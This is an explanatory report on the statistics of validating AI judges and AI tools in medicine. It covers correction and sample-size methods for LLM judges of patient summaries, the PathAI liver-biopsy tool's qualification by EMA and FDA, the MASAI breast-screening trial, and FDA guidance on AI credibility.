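Prediction-powered inference also assumes that the calibration set resembles the cases the judge will evaluate. Suppose the hospital, to get enough bad examples, fills half of the calibration set with summaries that earlier incident reviews had found unsafe. The experts label 50% of that set unsafe and the judge flags 47.5%, so the method adds 2.5 points to the flagged rate and estimates that 9.2% of summaries are unsafe. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 2%, because it measures sensitivity on the unsafe cases and specificity on the safe ones, so the mix of the two doesn't matter. Lee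 and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But it requires the judge to catch the incident-review cases about as often as other unsafe ones, which is doubtful if the incidents were the obvious failures.

### How many expert reviews a study needs

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes keeping the expert labels in the final estimate instead of using them only to test the judge. The study still measures the expert's rating, and the judge's ratings help fill in the cases that no expert saw.

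There are two obvious ways of filling them in. An analyst can predict the missing expert ratings from the judge's, which goes wrong if the prediction model is wrong. Or the analyst can use only the reviewed cases and weight each one by how unlikely it was to be reviewed, which is valid but wastes the judge's information. The doubly robust estimator combines them:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i + \frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - m_i)\right]$$

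Here $m_i$ is the predicted expert rating for case $i$, $y_i$ is the actual rating, $\pi_i$ is the probability that the case goes to an expert, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if it went and 0 if it didn't. If the hospital sends specialists one in five flagged summaries and one in a hundred passed summaries, the correction from each reviewed summary counts five times if the summary was flagged and a hundred times if it passed.

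The estimator is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are correct. The probabilities are unknown in most missing-data problems, but here the hospital chose them itself, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

Kim derives a sample-size formula from this. Let $n^*$ be the number of expert reviews the study would need without a judge, and $R^2$ the share of the variation in expert ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If every case has the same chance of review, the number of expert reviews needed is

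$$n = \frac{n^*(1 - R^2)}{1 - R^2\, n^*/N}$$

In Kim's example, the study needs the precision of 200 expert reviews, a pilot gives an $R^2$ of 0.70, and the judge rates 2,000 cases. The top line is 200 × 0.30 = 60 and the bottom is 1 − 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.93, so the study needs 65 expert reviews. The formula gives these requirements for other judges:

| $R^2$ | 400 judged cases | 2,000 judged cases | 20,000 judged cases | Floor |
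|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 181 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 101 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 21 | 20 |

Adding judged cases cannot reduce the number of expert reviews needed below $n^*(1 - R^2)$. In the example, going from 2,000 judged cases to 20,000 saves four expert reviews. Past a certain point, a hospital that wants more precision has to find a better judge or pay for more expert time.

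The hospital's judge agrees with the truth on 94.9% of summaries, but its $R^2$, which measures something different from agreement, is only about 0.23. Even with the judge, the hospital would therefore need at least 155 expert reviews to match the precision of 200 without it. When faults are rare, 200 reviews are too few for most purposes. To estimate the unsafe rate to within half a percentage point, the hospital would need about 3,000 expert reviews without the judge and 2,400 with it.

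The formula is also only as accurate as the pilot's estimate of $R^2$. If the study above plans for an $R^2$ of 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, its 65 reviews give the precision of about 126 reviews instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a low value. The method treats the expert ratings as the truth and doesn't account for disagreement among them.

### Sending experts where the judge is weak

Judges are often good at some parts of a task and bad at others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. It makes sense to divide the cases into groups, or strata, and have experts review more cases from the groups where the judge predicts their labels badly.

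Kim works through an example with two groups of 500 cases, with $R^2$ values of 0.8 and 0.3. To match the precision of 200 expert reviews, the best plan takes 33 reviews from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Equal sampling would take about 101, so stratifying saves about seven reviews. A poor split can be worse than not stratifying. Taking 150 reviews from the first group and 45 from the second just about reaches the same precision, with about twice as many reviews as the best plan. Across the designs Kim tried, the saving reached 12.9% when the $R^2$ values were 0.8 and 0.1, and was just over 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3. It was largest when most cases belonged to the group with the higher $R^2$.

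These savings are small partly because Kim's formula assumes expert ratings vary equally in both groups, which is far from true when faults are rare. Of the summaries the new judge flags, 27% are unsafe, compared with about 0.2% of those it passes. If the hospital splits its 300 reviews between 122 flagged and 178 passed summaries, the margin falls from 1.6 points to about 0.8, a much bigger gain than the judge offered under random sampling. But there is a two-in-three chance that the 178 passed summaries include none of the unsafe ones the judge missed. The hospital's estimate would then look precise but be based on no examples of the error it fears most.

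Choosing cases carefully can also make it cheaper to measure a judge's reliability. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) has several other language models score all the cases and calculates how well the judge agrees with them. It then draws 20 random subsets and sends experts the one where that agreement is closest to the level for the whole collection. Across 15 datasets, this method needed 32.5% fewer expert labels than random selection, and in a medical example it saved $1,041.67. However, the subset is typical only according to the AI models' scores. A fault that all the models miss does not affect their agreement, so the method cannot direct experts towards it.

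### The factor-of-two limit

The weak result for the hospital's judge reflects a general limit. Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method can use its verdicts to cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The theorem applies to yes-or-no verdicts on randomly sampled cases, no matter how many cases the judge reads.

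In the hospital example, the summary writer produces 20 unsafe summaries per thousand, and the judge makes 51 mistakes per thousand, two misses and 49 false alarms. The judge's errors outnumber the unsafe summaries, so most of the variation in its verdicts is noise. Dorner and colleagues show that $R^2$ can't exceed 0.5 under this condition. The effective sample size grows by a factor of at most $1/(1 - R^2)$, so it can at most double.

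A high agreement rate does not guarantee that an AI judge reduces the number of expert labels needed. For any agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100%, Dorner and colleagues construct a case in which the judge's verdicts have zero correlation with the truth and save no labels.

An uncorrected judge of this kind can also rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose several chatbots answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The best chatbot avoids more of the judge's mistakes than the others do, so it disagrees with the judge most often and the judge ranks it last. This happened when Dorner and colleagues had GPT-4 grade Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two artificially improved versions of it on a multiple-choice test, even though GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions.

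In experiments on that test and on a set of chatbot comparisons, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when strong models judged a very weak one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. These models are now far out of date, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges, so it still applies to better judges if the systems they check have improved just as much.

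The limit is higher if judging is much easier than doing the work. If the judge's error rate is $\varepsilon$ times that of the system it judges, the bound rises from 2 to $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge with a tenth of the system's error rate could in principle make each expert label worth 20 labels. An AI judge that works from a specialist's answer key, like the jury in Rouillard and colleagues' South African study, may well make far fewer mistakes than the system it judges, but a judge that uses a similar model and reads the same record as the summary writer probably doesn't.

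### Weak judges and large panels

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, measured how little a weak judge can add. They evaluated a system that looks up documents and then either answers a question or declines to. With 200 human-labelled examples, the 95% interval for how often it behaved properly was 9.4 points wide. Adding 5,000 examples labelled by GPT-4o mini, a small older model, narrowed it to 8.0 points, about what 75 more human labels would have done. The average error of the estimate hardly changed. The judge had recognized 88% of the system's correct answers but had also accepted 43% of its wrong ones.

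Adding more judges also spreads the expert labels more thinly. Seven judges that each give a yes-or-no verdict can produce 128 combinations, so 300 labels leave about two cases for learning what each combination means. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared a full table, which learns a separate answer for each combination, with simpler rules such as averaging or weighting the judges. The simpler rules had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, 11 of them statistically clear. The full table had lower error on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a particular pattern across six judges, but only once there were enough labels to cover the patterns. A hospital with a few hundred labels should probably just average its judges' verdicts.

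### New settings and convenience samples

Every correction so far uses the judge's error rates from the calibration set. Suppose a second hospital starts using the first hospital's judge, and its different record-keeping lowers the specificity from 95% to 93%. If 2% of summaries are unsafe there, as at the first hospital, the judge flags about 8.7% of them, and the old correction gives an estimate of 4.3%, more than double the true rate. The judge's output would look the same if the second hospital really had twice as many unsafe summaries.

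Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested judges that report a probability that an answer is correct. They adjusted each judge's probabilities using labels from one subject, such as mathematics or summarization, and applied the adjustment to another. Across 1,176 transfers, the difference in accuracy between the two subjects poorly predicted whether the adjustment would still work. A simpler adjustment fitted to just 16 labels from the new subject scored 0.09 on their measure of how often an adjustment did harm, compared with 0.34 for one carried over from the old subject. These rates are rough because most of the judges were small models and each subject had only 40 questions.

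They also proved that no method can guarantee a repair using only labelled cases from the old setting and unlabelled cases from the new one, unless it makes assumptions about how the two settings are related. The second hospital therefore needs some expert labels of its own, and even a small number is useful.

Convenience samples cause the same problem inside a single hospital. If the specialists label summaries from whichever ward volunteered, nobody knows the probability that a given summary would have been chosen. The doubly robust estimator is then right only if the predictions are right, an assumption the labels were supposed to make unnecessary. Three hundred summaries drawn at random from the whole hospital take doctors the same time to label as 300 from one department, and they are more useful.

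### Rare findings and AI-made reference labels

Low prevalence is an even bigger problem when AI verdicts serve as the reference labels for testing another AI. Radiology departments do this to check an AI image reader on thousands of scans. A language model extracts the diagnosis from the radiologist's report on each scan, and the department compares the image reader's results with those labels.

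Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 cases with an image reader that never made a mistake. When 10% of patients had the disease, and the language model recognized every real case but had a specificity of 90%, the image reader's sensitivity measured against the language model's labels was about 53%.

There are 1,000 real cases, and the language model wrongly labels 900 of the 9,000 healthy patients as diseased. The perfect image reader finds the 1,000 and correctly ignores the 900, so judged against the model's labels it appears to catch 1,000 of 1,900, or 53%. (The paper's abstract attaches the 53% to a specificity of 95%, which would give 69%.) At the 2% prevalence of the hospital example, a 95% specificity would make a perfect reader appear to catch only 29% of cases. The effect reverses for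 very common conditions. At 90% prevalence, the measured specificity fell to about 53% when the language model missed a tenth of the real cases.

Chavoshi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that labels this noisy make accurate estimation unattainable. Someone who knew the language model's error rates could correct for them much as above, provided the model's mistakes were unrelated to the image reader's. But when a disease is rare, they would need to know the model's specificity very precisely, and that takes expert labels. Without those labels, a department could reject an excellent image reader because of mistakes made by the language model that read the reports.

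### The average and the single case

A correction fixes the average but doesn't change any individual verdict. In the hospital example, the corrected rate of 2% is right, but only 360 of the 1,340 flagged summaries (27%) are unsafe.

Test results often make flags look more trustworthy than this. If half of the summaries in a test set are unsafe, 95% of the same judge's flags are correct. *RadCoT*, which describes a method for finding errors in radiology reports, used an error-enriched test set and projects that a smaller share of the method's flags would be correct in routine use. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* tested a model on 800 consecutive real reports. Errors were fairly common, appearing in 14.6% of the reports, and 56.5% of the model's flags were correct.

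The share of flags that are correct also varies by ward. Two-thirds of the hospital judge's flags are correct on a ward where 10% of summaries are unsafe, but only 8% are correct on a ward where 0.5% of summaries are unsafe, so the hospital-wide figure of 27% may not hold for any single ward.

Specialists could settle all 1,340 flagged cases in about 220 hours, but about 40 unsafe summaries would remain among those the judge passed. The figure of 40 is uncertain because it depends on the judge's sensitivity, which a random calibration set of 300 measures on only about six unsafe summaries. A judge that caught all six could still have a true sensitivity as low as 54%, in which case it would miss more than 180 of the 400 unsafe summaries. This uncertainty hardly affects the estimate of the average, but it matters a great deal to the patients whose unsafe summaries could be missed.

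If a flag only prompts a second look, doctors spend some time reviewing the 980 false alarms. If each flag were a refusal of treatment, the organization would wrongly turn away 980 people and could still truthfully report that about 2% of requests deserved refusal.

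## Two ways to show that a machine reading can replace an expert's

Before a regulator lets a machine's reading replace an expert's, the developer has to show that nothing important gets worse. The developer can show either that the machine agrees with a panel of experts about as well as another expert would, or that patients do at least as well when the machine helps read their images. In 2025, European and American regulators accepted a tool for scoring liver biopsies based on the first kind of evidence. A Swedish trial of breast screening, which reported its main result in January 2026, provides the second kind.

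### Liver biopsies in drug trials

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis, or MASH (formerly NASH), is a disease in which fat, inflammation and scarring build up in the liver, sometimes until it fails. Companies that test drugs for MASH take a small sample of each patient's liver before and after treatment. Pathologists score every sample for fat (steatosis, 0 to 3), lobular inflammation (0 to 3), swollen, damaged cells (ballooning, 0 to 2) and scarring (fibrosis, 0 to 4). These scores determine who can join a trial and whether the drug counts as having worked.

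Experts often disagree about the scores. In *Association of Histologic Disease Activity With Progression of Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease*, Kleiner, Brunt and colleagues (2019) measured agreement within the committee of pathologists that works with this scoring system. Kappa was 0.77 for steatosis and 0.75 for fibrosis, but only 0.54 for ballooning and 0.46 for inflammation. This can have a large effect on a trial's results. The European Medicines Agency's assessment of the new tool, *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), describes a phase 2 trial of the drug resmetirom in which one expert found that 56% of treated patients had improved by at least two points and another found 42%. Trials usually deal with this by having three pathologists agree on a score, which uses a lot of scarce expert time.

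### How PathAI built and tested its tool

PathAI, a company in Boston, built AIM-NASH to give the four scores from scanned slides. Seventy-six pathologists first marked features such as fat and scar tissue on thousands of slides, making 116,346 annotations. Neural networks learned from these marks to label every pixel. A second set of networks was then trained on ten pathologists' scores to score the labelled slides. During training, these networks estimated how far each of the ten tended to score high or low. The finished tool leaves out those personal tendencies, but it can't leave out a tendency that all ten share.

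PathAI tested the tool in four stages, on biopsies from drug trials that it had not used for training. The internal test covered 632 biopsies, and PathAI had not written down the pass mark beforehand. The next stage, the held-out test, used 250 biopsies from two other trials, and this time PathAI had written down the pass mark in advance. The tool passed, and PathAI locked the model.

The third stage, analytical validation, tested the algorithm without a pathologist on 607 samples. Laboratories also rescanned the slides of about 150 biopsies. When one laboratory scanned the same slides on three days, the tool's scores matched 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. When three laboratories each scanned them, the scores matched 85% to 91% of the time. PathAI had aimed to show agreement above 85% for every feature, but across laboratories it could do so with statistical confidence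 only for ballooning. Still, two pathologists reading the same slide gave the same score only 45% to 70% of the time.

Repeatable scores can still be wrong, as when a tool always scores fibrosis one stage too high. A constant error matters less in a drug trial than elsewhere because the trial measures change between the first biopsy and the second, so much of the error cancels out.

The last stage, clinical validation, tested the tool together with a pathologist on 1,501 biopsies (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2024, *Analytical and Clinical Validation of AIM-NASH*). Five pathologists, working as two panels, supplied the reference labels. Two of them scored each biopsy independently. If they disagreed, a third scored it without seeing their scores, and if all three differed, they discussed it. Eight other pathologists read the biopsies without AI, with at least three reading each biopsy.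 Six more used AIM-NASH, and one reading per biopsy counted towards the result. PathAI funded the study and employed many of its authors.

### Agreement with the panel

Researchers use a non-inferiority test to rule out that a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. PathAI used weighted kappa to measure how well AI-assisted and unassisted readings each matched the panel, and set the margin at 0.1. AI-assisted reading passed on a feature if the 95% interval for the difference in kappa (assisted minus unassisted) stayed above −0.1. It counted as superior if the interval stayed above zero.

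| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone | Assisted reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 | Non-inferior |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 | Superior |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 | Superior |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 | Non-inferior |

The tool helped most on ballooning and inflammation, the two features that experts find hardest. The advantage for ballooning also appeared in the analytical validation, but the result for inflammation is less secure. In the analytical validation, the tool scored 0.412 on inflammation and unassisted pathologists scored 0.402, which is almost the same. In the clinical validation, the tool did about as well as before, but the pathologists' score dropped to 0.297. The tool was therefore "superior" mainly because the pathologists did worse. PathAI attributed their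 lower score to differences between the drug trials that supplied the biopsies, and EMA accepted the explanation.

A margin of 0.1 is also hard to interpret. PathAI defended it on the grounds that it is half the width of a conventional band such as "moderate agreement" (0.4 to 0.6), and that agreement varied by about that much from one pair of experts to another. Neither argument shows how many patients a tool at the edge of the margin would misclassify, or how many drugs it would misjudge. In a large enough study, a tool could pass on inflammation with a kappa just above 0.2, because the pathologists' own kappa was so low.

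A bigger problem is that the tool and one pathologist were going to replace a panel, but the main test compared them with individual pathologists. EMA raised this, and PathAI responded by combining the unassisted readings into a second panel. Pulaski and colleagues report how well the two panels agreed. AI-assisted reading matched the first panel about as well as the second panel did for inflammation and ballooning, but it did worse for steatosis (a kappa of 0.68 against 0.75) and fibrosis (0.65 against 0.72).

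Pulaski and colleagues count all four features as non-inferior in this comparison too, but the result for fibrosis looks fragile. The two kappas differ by 0.07, though the paper's text gives the difference as 0.09. In the main comparison, the interval for fibrosis extended more than 0.03 either way, and an interval that wide around either figure would cross the margin. This matters because fibrosis is a strong predictor of patients' long-term outcomes.

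The tool was also weaker on early scarring. In identifying patients with little or no fibrosis (stages 0 and 1), the interval for the difference ran from −0.129 to 0.036, so AI-assisted reading missed the margin. AI-assisted reading was better than unassisted pathologists at recognizing patients in stages 2 and 3 but worse at excluding patients outside those stages. Many MASH trials recruit from stages 2 and 3, so trials that use the tool may enroll some patients whom a panel would have excluded.

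Under 1% of the biopsies were at stage 0, so the study had little chance of measuring performance at that stage. PathAI argued in its *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023) that two expert panels would probably show similar imbalances, depending on which panel served as the reference. This is probably true, and it is the main weakness of any proof by agreement, because a different panel could have produced a different result for the same tool.

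### How often pathologists overrode the tool

Pathologists' scores differed from AIM-NASH's by one point on 15% to 22% of biopsies, depending on the feature, and by two points on only 0.27% (steatosis) to 1.83% (fibrosis).

The second pair of figures shows how often pathologists overrode the tool, because the rules let them change a score only if it was off by at least two points. Smaller disagreements were recorded, but the tool's score stood. This is why the columns for the tool alone and the tool with a pathologist are nearly identical in the table above. Pathologists who used the tool also agreed with each other almost perfectly, with kappas from 0.906 to 1, because they were mostly passing on its score.

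The rule usefully stops pathologists from bringing back the personal habits that the tool is meant to remove. But one point is a large error in these trials, where a common measure of success is a one-stage improvement in fibrosis. A pathologist can be sure that the tool is wrong by that much and still be unable to change the score. For ballooning, which has only three levels, the pathologist can step in only when the tool scores 0 and the pathologist would score 2, or the reverse.

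Even the 15% to 22% may understate how often the pathologists would have disagreed with the tool if they had scored the slides first. Pairs of unassisted pathologists gave different scores 30% to 55% of the time. The gap may exist because the tool is closer to the middle of expert opinion than a typical pathologist is, or because seeing its score influenced the pathologists.

### What the regulators accepted

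In February 2025, EMA's committee for human medicines adopted a positive opinion on AIM-NASH. According to EMA's announcement, the committee can now accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid when a company applies to sell a drug. The opinion covers only one context of use, the exact task and workflow that the regulator has agreed to. One central pathologist reviews the slides and accepts or rejects each of the four scores, in place of a consensus of three readers. Companies may use the tool in phase 2 and phase 3 trials of MASH drugs to enrol patients and to measure results. They must scan the slides on an Aperio AT2 scanner.

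The FDA (2025) qualified the tool for MASH trials on December 8, 2025, its first qualification of an AI tool for drug development. It calls pathologists "fully responsible for final interpretation" and says they review the whole slide before accepting or rejecting the scores. It says only that assisted readings, compared with an expert consensus, were similar to those of individual pathologists. PathAI (2025) goes further and claims the tool is as accurate as a consensus of pathologists. The comparison between panels supports this for inflammation and ballooning, but not clearly for the other two features. PathAI also says that drug companies can rely on the qualification without a new FDA review of the tool for each drug, and that the tool is not for diagnosing patients.

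EMA's opinion covers only the locked model, because the validation results apply only to that model. PathAI may improve it, but a major change may require requalification, and every drug application has to report even minor changes. The company's examples of major changes include new equipment, new features and a new context of use. By the time of the opinion, PathAI had already gone through several versions, all of which it classed as low-risk, based partly on tests on a limited number of slides.

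EMA worried that small changes might add up. Non-inferiority testing adds to this risk if a company compares each version only with the one before, because each version can be slightly worse than the last and still pass. Testing each new version against the original expert labels avoids the problem.

A locked model can also perform worse over time as laboratories change their stains and trials start to recruit patients with milder disease or test drugs that affect the liver in new ways. EMA writes that nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to measure and manage this decline. For now, it wants applicants to document the tool's continuing performance in each drug application.

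### When the tool and the experts disagree about a drug

A trial can succeed or fail depending on how its biopsies are read. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* describes WAYFIND, a phase 2 trial of a three-drug combination in patients with cirrhosis caused by MASH. The combination missed its main goal for fibrosis when pathologists scored the biopsies, but met it when PathAI's tool scored them. PathAI concludes that the trial would have met its goal if it had used the tool from the start.

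The tool could be right, because random scoring errors blur the difference between a drug and a placebo, and a more consistent reader can detect a real effect that inconsistent readers missed. Random errors also can't systematically favor the drug if the reader doesn't know who received it. But a second reading of a failed trial gives the drug a second chance to succeed by luck. A drug might also change how liver tissue looks without making patients healthier, and Pulaski and colleagues acknowledge that drugs with new mechanisms could be difficult for the tool.

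EMA looked at several other reanalyses, which used the tool without a pathologist. One trial that had missed statistical significance reached it, while in another the apparent effect of lower doses of semaglutide shrank. The agency took these changes in both directions as a sign that the tool did not systematically favor drugs. This is reassuring about bias, but it doesn't show which reading was correct in any one trial. More data on how often the tool agrees with experts wouldn't settle WAYFIND either, because the question there is which of them was right when they disagreed. To answer it, someone would have to find out whether patients on the drugs later had less liver failure.

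Some evidence links the tool's readings to patients' later outcomes. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, the paper on the tool's development, reports that its continuous scores predicted how long patients with stage 3 or 4 fibrosis went without their disease progressing. However, the qualified tool reports whole-number scores. Predicting which patients will get worse is also easier than showing that a drug that improves the score will keep them well.

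### The MASAI trial

Swedish health services regularly invite women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, which two radiologists normally read. Radiologists at Lund University and their colleagues ran the MASAI trial to find out whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result.

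In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A radiologist therefore still looked at every mammogram, and the AI replaced the second reader for most women.

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, using AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

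Screening can find more cancers and still miss as many dangerous ones, so the main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The team had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, which required the upper end of the interval to be below 1.20, so the result narrowly met it.

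The university's headline is about fewer missed cancers, and the count was indeed lower. But the confidence interval includes an 18% increase, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse, but not whether it was better. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, though Gommers and colleagues report those differences only descriptively.

This margin is easy to understand. A 20% increase would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. A health service can debate whether nearly halving the reading work justifies that increase, but it could not weigh a difference of 0.1 in kappa this way.

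### What the extra cancers mean

Sensitivity in MASAI was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Interval cancers count as misses, so the figure with AI is the rate of cancers found at screening (6.4) divided by the sum of that rate and the interval cancer rate (6.4 + 1.55). Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the most favorable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed in the next two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused harm. The European experts consider real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.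 But slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the patient can also have these features. Longer follow-up would help distinguish the two and show whether the method affects deaths from breast cancer.

This question could not have come up in an agreement study, because such a study would have used the radiologists' standard double reading as the reference and counted the extra cancers that the AI helped to find as false alarms.

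MASAI tested a whole workflow, so it can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of marking suspicious areas. It also can't justify dropping the remaining radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every woman's mammograms in the trial.

The result also comes from only one version of the program, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on mammograms from Norway's screening program. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but for interval cancers the share stayed at about 45%. So an update changes which women get a second reader. The new version is probably at least as good, but nobody has tested it as MASAI tested the old one. A new trial would take years, since MASAI's results came almost five years after the first woman joined.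 A reasonable compromise is to run each new version on the mammograms from the trial, where follow-up has already shown who had cancer.

### Why outcome trials are rare

The precision of an outcome trial depends mostly on the number of bad outcomes, and MASAI had only 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women. If the two groups had had equal numbers, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.35, above the trial's margin. The trial passed because the AI group had fewer interval cancers, whether through better reading or luck. To have an 80% chance of passing if the two methods are equally good, a trial with this margin would need about 940 interval cancers, and therefore more than half a million women.

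Breast screening comes closer to this than almost any other area of medicine, because large numbers of women go through the same procedure and cancer registries and hospitals record what happens to them. The hospital that wants an AI judge for its patient summaries is in a much worse position. If one in 20 of the 400 unsafe summaries among its 20,000 leads to an injury, that is only about 20 injuries, so the same kind of trial would need nearly a million summaries.

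For the liver tool, even a very large number of patients would not be enough, because a wrong score in a drug trial mostly harms future patients, who get a useless drug or never get a useful one. To measure that harm directly, regulators would have to randomly assign drugs rather than patients to be judged by the tool or by a panel, then wait to see which decisions turned out well. There are far too few MASH drugs for this.

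Companies could run a more modest test. Full approval of a MASH drug depends on evidence, collected over several years, that patients do better. When those results arrive, researchers could compare how well the tool's and the panel's scores of the stored biopsies predicted which patients' livers failed. The comparison would need no new patients or random assignment, and it would show whether the tool or the panel was right more often when they disagreed.

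## What regulators require before release

PathAI had to convince two regulators before drug companies could rely on its liver tool. The hospital with 20,000 patient summaries could probably start using its AI judge tomorrow without showing the test results to anyone. The difference comes from how the law classifies each tool. American regulators ask for evidence when an AI system is a medical device or when a company uses its output to support a drug application. The European Union also covers a list of sensitive uses, such as marking exams. A judge that fits none of these categories may have no regulator, even if its mistakes could affect many patients.

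### The FDA's seven steps for AI evidence about drugs

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI whose output helps show that a drug is safe, effective or properly made. It describes seven steps for establishing a model's credibility, meaning justified trust in its performance for a particular context of use.

The first two steps are to state the question and the context of use. In the FDA's first example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to pick out low-risk participants who can go home. The company has to state in the context of use that the model alone will decide.

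The third step is to rate the model's risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Both are high in this example, so the risk is high. In the second example, an AI system uses images to check whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right volume. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

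That second rating seems generous. A sample will reveal a batch that is filled wrongly throughout, but it is poor at catching scattered errors. If one vial in 500 is underfilled, a manufacturer that measures 20 has about a 4% chance of finding any. A hospital that spot-checks a few of its judge's verdicts has much the same problem, and it shouldn't get credit for lower risk unless it shows that the checks would find the errors that matter.

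In the fourth step, the company plans how to test the model. It describes how it trained the model and who labelled the data. It tests the model on separate cases, for example from another trial or health system, and reports every performance figure with a confidence interval. It has to describe how the reference labels were produced and how well that method performs, so it can't just present its experts' verdicts as the truth. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together, as PathAI did.

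In steps five and six, the company carries out the plan and reports the results and any departures from the plan. In step seven, the company and the FDA decide whether the model is good enough. If it isn't, the company can use other evidence to rely less on the model, test more rigorously, add safeguards, change the modeling approach, or narrow or abandon the intended use.

The FDA sets no minimum sensitivity, number of experts or sample size. Companies propose their own criteria, which should be stricter for riskier models, and the agency urges them to discuss the criteria with it early. This flexibility makes sense for guidance that covers both models that check vials and models that assess patients, but an outsider can't tell from the guidance whether a particular test would pass.

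The framework is also still a draft, according to the FDA drug center's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* and, as of late August 2026, the law firm Covington. The timetable is unclear, partly because the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer both left this year (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). Even a final version would contain recommendations rather than legal requirements, though a company that ignored them would risk having its evidence rejected.

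### Planned changes to a model

Makers of AI medical devices normally have to return to the FDA before they make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them get approval for certain changes in advance. According to the agency's December 2024 guidance on these plans, makers should describe the changes, explain how they will make and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks.

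The maker of an AI scan reader might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The maker could commit to releasing the new version only if its sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of expert-labelled scans stay above stated minimums. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another submission.

The FDA was approving such plans by 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The plans are optional and apply only to devices, so the MedJUDGE review by Li and colleagues overstates the FDA's guidance when it describes it as mandating ongoing evaluation of adaptive AI.

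These plans also work best when the developer controls the changes. Many AI judges run on a language model from another company, which may update it without asking or telling anyone. The FDA wants device makers to evaluate the finished product whatever model it uses, and has asked for ideas on how they could detect such updates.

One cheap option is to rerun the judge on its calibration set every night. Croxford and colleagues reported a cost of five cents per summary, so 300 summaries would cost $15. This would take no expert time because the labels already exist. It would catch many changes in the model, but not changes in the patients or in how doctors write their notes.

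### Decision-support software that needs no review

In 2016, Congress exempted some software for clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on which software qualifies. It has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
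3. It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

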